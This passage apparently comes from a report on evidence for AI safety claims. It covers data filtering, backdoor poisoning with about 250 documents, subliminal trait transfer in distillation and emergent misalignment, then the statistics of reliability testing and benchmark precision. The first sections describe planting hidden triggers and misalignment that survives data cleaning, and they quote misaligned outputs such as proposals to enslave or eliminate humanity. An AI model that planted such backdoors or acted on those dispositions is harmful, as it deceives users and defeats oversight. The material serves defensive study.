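Filtering reduced the model's score to the level of guessing when the model could not compare the answer choices. Its multiple-choice score stayed well above 25%, perhaps because some clues in the wording remained. Filtering hardly changed the model's general ability.

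The gap was also harder to fill than earlier safeguards were to remove. Anyone can alter a model whose parameters are public, and developers had found that a few hundred steps of extra training, or fewer, could undo safeguards added after pretraining. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, with medicine as their stand-in topic. The effect grew with model size, and for their largest models it was a 7,000-fold slowdown in learning medicine, measured in computation.

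The computing needed to overcome this resistance is cheap. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it would cost less than $100 to reverse the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance*, if suitable text is available. Their own protein models regained the lost ability for about $80 at most. O'Brien and colleagues had already suggested that obtaining such text may be the real obstacle. Their biology test and its documents are part of a larger collection, also covering cybersecurity, that cost over $200,000 to produce.

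Filtering has other limits. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may not need the knowledge that filtering removed. Answering test questions is also very different from being able to make a weapon, and models of this size are weak by current standards. In a trial that included ordinary web pages, the term list caught 98% of the target documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless.

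Filtering may also fail to prevent some kinds of behaviour. Other researchers had removed toxic text from pretraining data and found that the models, after safety training, were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but fails for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests. If they are right, a safety case can use a well-tested filter as evidence that a model lacks specific knowledge, but not that it lacks a general tendency.

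The researchers went further and trained the filtered models on false biology, using papers that a language model had rewritten to include errors. They expected the models to do worse on the test, but the scores often went up. The researchers think the false papers still familiarised the models with the style and vocabulary of biology, which was enough to exploit weaknesses in the questions.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

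A term list can find hazardous biology because the subject has its own vocabulary, but poisoned documents may share no distinctive terms, and there may be very few of them. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training text. That would have protected large models, because even 0.1% of their text is far more than an attacker could plausibly supply.

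In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published evidence against this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. They wanted the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular trigger phrase appeared in the input and to write normally otherwise, because this effect is harmless and easy to measure.

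One hundred poisoned documents were too few, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest models and 0.00016% for the largest. In separate fine-tuning experiments, the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests that it otherwise refused. Success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

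Anthropic cautions in its summary of the study that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant. More training on clean text also slowly weakened the effect. Later stages of training may do the same, according to *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), which studied poison that makes a model favour one named thing over another. After fine-tuning to follow instructions, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%. This result qualifies the 250-document finding but does not overturn it, because the two largest models had only 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters and the poison was meant to create a preference rather than a hidden trigger.

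Even a diligent reader has little chance of finding so few documents. Suppose that 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned and that an inspector reads 10,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance of coming across at least one is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 1 − e^(−0.025) ≈ 2.5%.

The inspector finds nothing in 39 out of 40 such inspections. A 95% chance of finding at least one poisoned document would require reading about 1.2 million documents, which at one minute each would take 20,000 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. Even this overstates the inspector's chances, because it assumes that the reader recognises a poisoned document on sight and that the collection is smaller than modern pretraining collections, which O'Brien and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of documents or more. With 300 million documents, the chance that the original inspection finds one falls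 from 2.5% to 0.8%.

Software can scan every document, but somebody has to tell it what to look for. Anthropic still thinks data poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the defender examines the data and the trained model.

### Traits carried by unrelated data

Reading every document would not reveal a fault that is invisible in all of them. Developers often train a student model to imitate the output of a teacher model, which is called *distillation*. They first filter the teacher's output to remove anything they don't want the student to learn. Cloud, Le and colleagues found one way this filtering can fail (*Subliminal Learning*, 2025; published in *Nature*, April 2026).

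Researchers instructed GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, to favour owls and had this "teacher" produce sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that did not match a strict numbers-only format and fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1, the "student", on the rest. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), the student named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. The effect also appeared when the training data was computer code.

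More worrying traits passed on in the same way. One teacher was *misaligned*, meaning it gave harmful answers its developers did not intend. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output, but the student still became misaligned. In another version, they trained the student on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems, keeping only correct and harmless examples. That student also became misaligned, while students of ordinary teachers did not. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student proposed eliminating humanity, according to Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'*.

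Cloud and colleagues tried to find the traits in the data by reading many examples themselves, asking language models to classify the data, and giving a model the examples in its input instead of training it on them. None of these methods detected the traits reliably.

The effect mostly depends on the teacher and the student starting from the same base model. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Alibaba's Qwen2.5. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports a similar failure to transfer between Qwen and OLMo, another family of models. After training on numbers from an OLMo teacher that favoured dogs, a Qwen student named dogs as its favourite 5.2% of the time, down from 10.1%.

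A little mathematics shows why a shared starting point matters. Let the student have parameters θ and the teacher θ + δ, where δ is a small change that gives the teacher its trait. For an input *x*, let J(*x*) be the table of rates at which each output changes as each parameter changes. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about J(*x*)δ. One small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's parameters by ηJ(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)δ, where η is a small positive number that sets the length of the step. To see whether this moves the student towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

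δᵀ · ηJ(*x*)ᵀJ(*x*)δ = η‖J(*x*)δ‖² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so to this approximation the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whether *x* concerns owls or numbers. If the two models start from different parameters, the difference between their outputs is no longer J(*x*)δ, and the argument fails. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem of this kind for a single small step. Their experiments took many steps, and the owl teacher got its trait from an instruction rather than a change in parameters, so the theorem only partly explains the result.

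Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. If so, developers who update the whole model have less to worry about. *Beyond Owls* (2026), however, reports the transfer of a new skill, a hidden trigger and a tendency to cheat at computer tasks, though the results were sensitive to the exact set-up. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) describe a modified form that works between different model families and survived all 11 data-cleaning defences they tried. Using different base models therefore does not guarantee safety, though a matching base model is still a warning sign.

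### Narrow fine-tuning with broad effects

An inspector can also see a fault plainly and misjudge what it will do. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, including illegal advice and assertions that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, and with the newer GPT-4.1 the rate rose to about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this effect *emergent misalignment*.

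In control experiments by Betley and colleagues, models fine-tuned on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models fine-tuned on the same insecure code when the user's request explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Counting security flaws would not distinguish this harmless data from the harmful data, because only the requests differ. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intention the examples imply, since code with a secret flaw looks like the work of someone who means harm.

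Training data can corrupt a model even when no single example looks bad. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a description of an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a model on the benevolent goals of the robot hero of *Terminator 2*. When the prompt gave the year as 1984, the model switched to the murderous goals of the robot in the first film. The model had presumably learned to link the two characters during pretraining, and someone inspecting the fine-tuning data would have found only the benevolent goals.

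Spreading bad examples over more subjects may not help either. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found that doing so increased broad misalignment when the total amount of bad data stayed fixed.

In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues reproduced the effect but found that it depends heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier researchers had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of this rapid recovery disappeared once Rao and colleagues allowed for differences in answer length. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a review of the earlier work, describes the effect as robust across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, and its cause as unsettled. The effect is real, but nobody can yet look at a set of examples and reliably predict how strong it will be. Most of the experiments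 used examples written at least partly by language models. When researchers used incorrect answers written by people, misalignment appeared mostly together with incoherent output, which is easier to notice.

### What a clean inspection supports

Inspection works well for common faults. If a checker examines 1,000 reference answers and finds 50 wrong, the true error rate is very likely between 3.8% and 6.5%, and reading the 50 will often show whether they share a cause. A checker who knows which slices of the data matter can count the examples in each. Inspection gives much weaker evidence about rare faults. If an inspector reads 10,000 random documents out of 100 million and finds nothing wrong, they can claim with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 30,000 of the 100 million have a fault they would recognise. That is 120 times the number of poisoned documents that Souly and colleagues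 needed. A clean inspection gives no evidence about faults that no reader can recognise.

Developers have three main ways to make up for this, and the most direct is to control where data come from. Taking text only from known publishers gives an attacker fewer ways to insert harmful text. A record of which model generated each data set, and of that model's history, would reveal the conditions under which hidden traits spread most easily. Cloud and colleagues, quoted by Live Science, suggest something similar when they say that safety evaluations may need to examine "the origins of models and training data" as well as behaviour. But a trusted source can still supply bad data, and cryptographic records can prove only that a file has not changed since someone registered it. Controlling sources also does not help prevent emergent misalignment when developers write the harmful examples themselves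 in good faith.

Testing the trained model catches effects whose causes are not visible in the data. If a model gives misaligned answers to 20% of a certain kind of question, asking 20 such questions has a 99% chance of producing at least one misaligned answer. But Betley and colleagues found more misalignment when they asked for answers as code, like the training examples, and some models that had seemed unaffected then gave misaligned answers. A useful test therefore includes questions that imitate the fine-tuning data. It should also compare the model with one fine-tuned on matching harmless data, as *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* does in its tests of eight kinds of misbehaviour.

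Ordinary testing rarely reveals a hidden trigger. Souly and colleagues' models wrote normally on test prompts without the trigger, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is very unlikely to guess it, because a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 2.5 billion two-word phrases. This is an extreme case of the population difference, U − P, in the gap equation, since the trigger almost never occurs in the test cases but an attacker can supply it at will once the model is in use.

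Researchers are therefore trying to find faults inside the model, where a hidden trait has to leave a mark. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* traces broad misalignment to a small set of directions that existed in the model's internal activity before fine-tuning. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and strengthening them in a model without that fine-tuning produced misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's internal activity on particular questions before fine-tuning to predict how it would score on them afterwards. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method that identified and prevented the transfer of hidden traits without making the student model worse at its task. Draganov and colleagues, whose attack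 survived every attempt to clean the data, also recommend examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

These methods are promising, but a safety case cannot yet rely heavily on them. Over repeated rounds of harmful and corrective fine-tuning, Rao and colleagues tracked internal measurements that others had proposed as signs of emergent misalignment. They found that the measurements did not consistently rise and fall with the model's behaviour.

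## How much test data a safety claim needs

Developers rely on testing to find out what the finished model does, whatever faults its training data contain. If the test set is representative, every reference answer is right, and no test case reached the training data, then three of the four terms in the gap equation are zero. The measured failure rate then differs from the rate in use only by the sampling difference, E − M. The more test cases there are, the smaller this difference is likely to be.

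### A test with no failures

Let *p* be the failure rate in use and *n* the number of independent test cases. The system gets all of them right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. A high failure rate makes a clean run unlikely, so the tester looks for the rates at which its probability is 5% or less:

(1 − *p*)^*n* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≤ ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so the condition becomes *p* ≥ 3/*n*. Any system with a failure rate above 3/*n* would fail at least once in at least 95% of such tests. If the test produces no failures, the tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

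Testing 3,000 cases without a failure supports a claim that a system's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. A claim of 1 in a billion takes three billion cases without a failure. Aviation rules use 1 in a billion per flight hour for catastrophic failures, and three billion hours is about 342,000 years of continuous flight. If a language model refuses all of 1,000 dangerous requests, its failure rate on such requests could still be 0.3%. At that rate, a million such requests would produce about 3,000 dangerous answers.

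Each failure during the test raises the number of cases needed for the same claim.

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to claim at most 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10,500 |
| 10 | 17,000 |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans 3,000 cases, sees one failure and then continues to 4,700 gives a bad system two chances to pass. A system that fails exactly 1 time in 1,000 would pass this extended test 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers repair the model after a failure, they have a new model and must restart the count from zero.

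The clean-run test is also hard for good systems to pass. A system that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. To have a 90% chance, it would have to fail no more than about 1 time in 28,000.

### Measuring a rate that isn't close to zero

A camera model that misses a sign in one image out of ten will never have a long clean run. Its developers need to know how far the measured rate may lie from the true one, and Hoeffding's inequality, a general theorem about averages, sets a limit. For *n* independent cases and a tolerance ε,

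Pr(|U − M| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

If δ is the largest acceptable probability of exceeding the tolerance, solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

Pai applies this to the aircraft warning system that looks for No Entry signs. The safety assessment allows it to overlook a sign at most 2 times in 10,000 taxi operations. The software confirms a sign if the model detects it in at least 6 of 12 images, so it takes 7 misses to lose one. If the model misses each image independently with probability *m*, the chance of losing the sign is

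Σ C(12, *i*) *m*^*i* (1 − *m*)^(12−*i*), for *i* from 7 to 12,

where C(12, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* of the 12 images. This reaches 2 in 10,000 when *m* is about 12.4%. Pai therefore asks for a measured miss rate of at most 10%, and takes half the distance between 10% and 12.4% as the tolerance, which is 0.012. With δ = 0.001, the formula gives 7.601/0.000288, or 26,393 independent images.

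Combining 12 images of a sign lets a mediocre detector meet a strict target, but only if its misses are independent. If a dirty lens made all 12 results agree every time, a detector that misses the sign in 10% of images would miss 10% of signs, 500 times the permitted rate.

Hoeffding's inequality holds whatever the true rate is, so it is safe to use, but it requires more test cases than necessary. At a miss rate near 10%, the usual bell-curve approximation needs about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and confidence. The excess is much larger for rare failures. Halving the tolerance in Hoeffding's formula quadruples the number of cases, so a tolerance of 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence takes about 1.8 million. If the test produces no failures, 3,000 cases are enough.

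For some software, proof can replace part of the sampling. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) describes a small safety monitor that can go wrong only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in about 0.57% of uses. A single automated proof rules out failure in the other 99.43%. The tester then samples only inputs of 50 or more, where each run is about 175 times as informative as a run sampled from all uses. On programs whose rare failures are concentrated in a small range of inputs like this, the paper's tool needed up to 100 times fewer runs than plain sampling. The tool requires whole-number inputs and a known probability for every range of them, and nobody can specify these probabilities for camera images or conversations.

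### Ten thousand frames from a hundred drives

These formulas assume that test cases are independent, but many test sets contain clusters of related cases. Suppose a team records 100 drives and takes 100 frames from each. If low sun blinds the detector in one frame, it probably does so in the next, so the second frame adds little information.

Write *k* for the number of drives, *m* for the frames in each, and σ² for the variance of a single result. Let ρ be the correlation between two results from the same drive, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always agree. The sum of one drive's results has *m* variances of σ² and *m*(*m* − 1) covariances of ρσ², so its variance is *m*σ²[1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]. Adding up *k* independent drives and dividing by *n*² = (*km*)² gives the variance of the measured failure rate:

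(σ²/*n*) · [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ].

With independent cases it would be σ²/*n*. The *effective sample size*, the number of independent cases that would give the same precision, is therefore

*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ] = 10,000 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 198

when the correlation is 0.5. If the measured failure rate is 10%, a naive calculation gives a margin of error of ±0.6 percentage points, and the correct one gives ±4.2.

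More frames from the same drives would hardly help. As *m* grows, the effective size approaches *k*/ρ, which is 200 here, so even a million frames per drive would add only two independent cases. Taking 10 frames from each of 1,000 drives would give the same 10,000 frames an effective size of about 1,800. The same correction applies to Pai's requirement: 2,200 approaches to a sign, with 12 images each, would supply 26,400 images, but at a correlation of 0.5 their effective size would be only about 4,060. Language-model tests have the same problem when someone writes 50 dangerous requests and rewords each one 20 times.

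If a test produces no failures, the tester cannot use it to estimate how correlated failures are. One cautious option is to count whole drives rather than frames. A hundred drives without a failure support the claim that fewer than about 3% of drives contain a failure, however many frames the team recorded.

### 275 million miles and 271 million miles

The best-known use of the clean-run formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, in which Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

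That is the most favourable case. If some deaths occur, estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of demonstrating a true improvement of 20% over human drivers would require 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same fleet. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, points to two predecessors of this argument in aerospace, from almost a quarter of a century earlier.

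By the end of June 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The two calculations involve nearly the same mileage but differ in almost everything else.

| | Kalra and Paddock's calculation | Waymo's analysis |
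|---|---|---|
| Distance | 275 million miles | 271.3 million miles |
| Event counted | Deaths | Crashes with any injury |
| Human rate | 0.0109 per million miles, all US roads | 3.77 per million miles, surface streets in Waymo's areas |
| Events | None, by assumption | About 180, against about 1,020 expected of human drivers |
| Software | One unchanging system | Every release so far |

Waymo's cars were in about 180 injury crashes, enough to estimate their crash rate to within roughly 15%. That margin is far too small to explain the 82% difference between their rate and that of human drivers. The comparison depends more on the human rate, which Waymo raised because it assumes that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about 74%. Waymo's cars were in about 3 crashes that caused a serious injury or death, 95% fewer than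 the 58 expected at the human rate.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, so it does not report them separately. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would fall just short of the 95% standard. Kalra and Paddock also concluded that nobody could drive enough miles before releasing the cars to the public. Waymo drove these miles after release, and it describes the analysis as a check on earlier release decisions, which are based on its safety case.

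Software changes matter because both the clean-run formula and Hoeffding's inequality describe one system with one failure rate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires reliability testing to use the same software version that the claim covers. Waymo pools its releases because each one alone would have too few crashes to analyze. The pooled rate fairly measures how the service has performed so far, but it could hide a bad update. If the release that drove the latest tenth of the miles had crashed at twice the rate of the others, it would have added about 18 crashes to the total, which is less than the total's margin of error.

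### Starting from what the engineers already believe

The calculation behind the 275 million miles also assumes that the assessor knows nothing about the car beforehand. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, object that a careful design and earlier tests may justify strong expectations before the car reaches the road. Bayesian inference can include these expectations in a *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. This gives the probability that the system is good enough, whereas a 95% confidence level describes how often the test would catch a bad system.

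Hardly anyone can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, so in *conservative Bayesian inference* the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports. The method then searches all the priors that fit those beliefs for the one that gives the least favourable result (*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, 2020).

Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system fails at most 1 time in 10,000, and needs 95% confidence that it fails at most 1 time in 1,000. If the test has no failures, the worst prior puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the highest that still meets the target. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, where a system is too unreliable but as likely as possible to survive the test. After *n* clean cases, the confidence is

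0.9(0.9999)^*n* / [0.9(0.9999)^*n* + 0.1(0.999)^*n*].

This reaches 95% confidence after 830 cases instead of 3,000. An assessor who started only 50% sure would need 3,270 cases, so a weak prior belief doesn't reduce the testing needed. By the same formula, someone who is already 90% sure that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate would need about 69 million miles without a death instead of 275 million.

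The result then depends heavily on the assessor's 90% confidence, which has to come from reviews, simulations and experience with similar systems. If that figure is too high, the result will be overconfident, because the method makes conservative assumptions only about what the assessor has not specified. Repeating the calculation with 80% or 70% shows how much of the conclusion comes from the assessor's belief rather than the test.

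The calculation can also allow for doubt about whether test results are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, include the assessor's confidence that one failure makes another more or less likely. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, describe a case in which an assessor has some doubt about independence. As the run without failures grows, the assessor's worst-case confidence first rises, then falls towards zero. A very long run without failures may mean that the system is reliable or that it has been operating in a long stretch of easy conditions, and under the worst-case prior, the second explanation becomes increasingly likely as the run grows.

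### Records that leave out the type of failure

Salako and Muhammad mainly examine how much detail a failure record needs. They consider a self-driving car's safety monitor, which either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. The monitor can fail by raising a false alarm or missing a danger. Many records give only the number of failures, and one might expect a conservative method to make up for the missing detail.

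It does so only while there are no failures. In their example, the assessor starts 90% sure that the monitor fails at most about once in 9 billion decisions, and wants 95% confidence in a slightly looser limit. The assessor reaches 95% after a long run without a failure, but then the monitor fails once. How many more decisions without a failure it takes to restore that confidence depends on the monitor's record and on what the assessor can rule out in advance.

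| Failure record | What the assessor rules out beforehand | Further clean decisions needed after about 9 × 10¹¹ |
|---|---|---|
| Number of failures only | An overall failure rate of almost zero | About 10¹⁰ |
| Type of each failure | A rate of almost zero for either type | About 10¹³ |
| Type of each failure | An overall failure rate of almost zero | No finite number is enough |

The last row follows from the formula for the probability of the record. Let *f* be the false-alarm rate and *g* the rate of missed dangers. The probability of one missed danger and *n* − 1 correct decisions, in a given order, is

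*g*(1 − *f* − *g*)^(*n*−1).

An assessor who has ruled out only a tiny overall failure rate must still allow for a good monitor that sometimes raises false alarms but never misses a danger, so that *g* = 0. The worst-case prior puts all its confidence in that monitor. One missed danger then makes the formula zero, and more successes can't raise it. If the record doesn't give the type of failure, *g* at the front of the formula becomes *f* + *g*, which is above zero, so confidence can recover and the assessor can end up more confident than if the record had identified the failure as a missed danger.

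Salako and Muhammad use the extreme prior behind the last row to show that an assessor needs evidence about each type of failure separately, for instance from the error rates of similar monitors. They do not recommend it as a belief, and few people would hold it. The factor of 1,000 between the other two rows matters more in practice. When records are incomplete, they propose repeating the calculation for every possible division of the failures into types and keeping the lowest confidence. With two failures, the possible divisions are two false alarms, two missed dangers, or one of each.

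Better records would avoid the problem, although it is not always obvious how to classify an event. If the monitor intervenes and the car brakes, nobody sees whether the car would have collided with something without braking. Engineers have to reconstruct the manoeuvre in a simulation before they can call the intervention a false alarm, so Salako and Muhammad suggest recording the inputs, driving conditions and software version with every decision. Their reliability targets are illustrative, and their calculations assume that every failure is correctly classified.

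### How uncertain is a benchmark score?

Randomness in a language model's answers is another source of variation in its benchmark score, so the score's precision depends on what it is meant to measure. NIST calls a model's long-run accuracy on the benchmark's fixed questions *benchmark accuracy* and its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions *generalized accuracy*.

Let *p*ᵢ be the chance that the model answers question *i* correctly. If evaluators ask *n* questions *r* times each, the variance of the score is

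W/(*nr*) for benchmark accuracy, and B/*n* + W/(*nr*) for generalized accuracy.

W is the average of *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ), which measures how inconsistently the model answers the same question, and B is the variance of *p*ᵢ across questions. For example, on a benchmark of 200 questions, a model might always answer 140 correctly, always get 20 wrong, and be right half the time on the other 40. Its accuracy would be 80%, W would be 0.05 and B would be 0.11.

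| Attempts at each question | 95% margin, benchmark accuracy | 95% margin, generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.1 points | ±5.5 points |
| 10 | ±1.0 point | ±4.7 points |

Asking each question ten times instead of once cuts the first margin by two thirds but barely changes the second. Repeated attempts at one question are correlated, like frames from one drive. The correlation is B/(B + W), or about 0.69, so the 2,000 answers give only as much information as about 280 independent ones. Evaluators need more questions to learn about the wider population.

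NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, notes that one model can therefore be significantly better than another on a fixed benchmark without being significantly better on similar questions in general. It also notes that the usual formula, the standard deviation of the results divided by √*n*, gives a valid margin for generalized accuracy but too wide a margin for benchmark accuracy.

NIST also tried a more elaborate method, a generalized linear mixed model, on 22 language models and three benchmarks. It estimates a difficulty for each question and an ability for each language model, and uses the pattern across all the results to narrow the margins of error. The narrower margins depend on extra assumptions about how difficulty varies, although the method gives evaluators some ways to check them. It also helps evaluators decide whether to add questions or repeat the ones they have. For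 example, a set of language models scored about 83% both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on the tables varied more from question to question, so extra questions would help more there, while extra attempts would help more on the arguments, where results varied more from attempt to attempt.

A larger benchmark gives a more precise estimate only for questions like those it contains. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI, gives the example of a model that passes 430 of 500 questions, or 86%. The margin of error is about ±3 points for questions drawn in the same way. With 50,000 such questions it would shrink to ±0.3 points, but the evaluators would know no more about how the model handles different wording, other kinds of task or the conditions of use.

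## When test cases differ from the conditions of use

A larger test of the same kind does not change the population difference, U − P. To estimate that difference, a tester has to know how often the system fails under each condition and how often each condition occurs in use.

### The failure rate in use as a weighted sum

Divide the conditions of use into slices so that every case falls into exactly one. Let *u*ⱼ be the share of use in slice *j*, and *f*ⱼ the failure rate in that slice. Grouping the cases by slice turns the formula for the failure rate in use into

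U = Σ *u*ⱼ*f*ⱼ.

Suppose a pedestrian detector fails in 0.1% of cases by day and 5% at night. If a tenth of the cases in use are at night, then

U = 0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 5% = 0.59%,

and if four tenths are at night, then

U = 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5% = 2.06%.

The same detector fails 3.5 times as often for the second customer as for the first. A tester who knows both slice rates can calculate the right failure rate for either customer, if the test included enough night driving to measure the 5%.

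No such correction is possible for conditions that the test left out. Let *m* be the share of use in those conditions. Then

U = (1 − *m*) × (failure rate in tested conditions) + *m* × (failure rate in untested conditions).

The test gives no information about the last rate, which could be as high as 100%. So even if the system never fails in the tested conditions, its overall failure rate could be as high as *m*. If a car meets snow in 2% of its driving and the test had no snow, the test alone cannot support a claimed failure rate below 2%, however many cases the car passes. Kläs and colleagues' allowance for use outside the intended scope follows the same reasoning. Engineers can lower this limit with other evidence. For example, a convincing argument that the car fails in at most a tenth of snowy cases would lower it to 0.2%. They can also keep the car off the road when it snows.

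A slice with very few test cases is nearly as troublesome as an empty one. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) broke down an object detector's results on a public collection of driving images, counting how many of the people in the images the detector found.

| Conditions | People in the images | Share found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 58% |
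| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 23% |

The overall figure barely reflects performance in fog. Even if people in fog at dawn or dusk made up 5% of the total instead of 0.09%, the overall share found would fall only to 63%. With 22 cases, the true share found in fog could be anywhere from about 8% to 45%, and the range should be wider if several of those people stood in the same image. Herd and colleagues list this slice as needing more testing before use, but the data already point to a weakness, because even the top of the range is 20 points below the average.

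Weighting the slices gave an overall estimate of 65.3%, the same as the plain average. The two had to match because the weights came from the same images. Weighting by slice corrects a mismatch between test cases and real use only if the weights are each slice's share of cases in real use.

### Measuring a rate and looking for weaknesses

*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) gives an example in which two competent testers disagree. A model that tells dogs from cats correctly classifies 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A customer in Germany, where there are about three dogs for every four cats, asks both testers for the model's accuracy.

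| | Dogs | Cats | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tester | 100 | 900 | 94% |
| Second tester | 900 | 100 | 86% |
| Random photographs in Germany | 429 | 571 | 90.7% |

Both testers could have reached 90.7% by weighting their results by the true ratio, but their estimates would have been less precise. The first tester has only 100 dogs, so the weighted figure has a margin of about ±3.1 points, compared with ±1.8 for 1,000 animals in the right proportions.

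Proportional sampling, which draws test cases in the proportions of real use, is the simplest way to estimate a rate but a poor way to find rare dangers. If a condition occurs once in 10,000 cases, a proportional sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. Testers who want to find weaknesses therefore deliberately collect hard cases or try to cover every listed condition, which is the purpose of the completeness requirement in AMLAS. They can use the resulting failure counts to see where a system fails, but to estimate how often it will fail in use, they need to weight the counts by how common each kind of case is.

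A system's score on hard test cases is easy to misread as its accuracy in ordinary use. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The Google researchers kept a question only if at least one model on a trial panel had got it wrong. They grouped the questions into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants.

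The best five of 18 newer models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The same five met a stricter standard, answering all four questions in a family correctly four times each, on an average of 86% of families. Neither figure estimates how often these models fail in use, because the researchers chose questions that tend to trip up models. The overall scores also depend on the mix of subjects. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon met the stricter standard on 97.5% of the families about mathematics and following procedures but only 69.9% of those about vision. Its overall score of 80.5% reflects the researchers' decision to include 51 vision families, so it would not match the experience of someone who never sends the model a picture.

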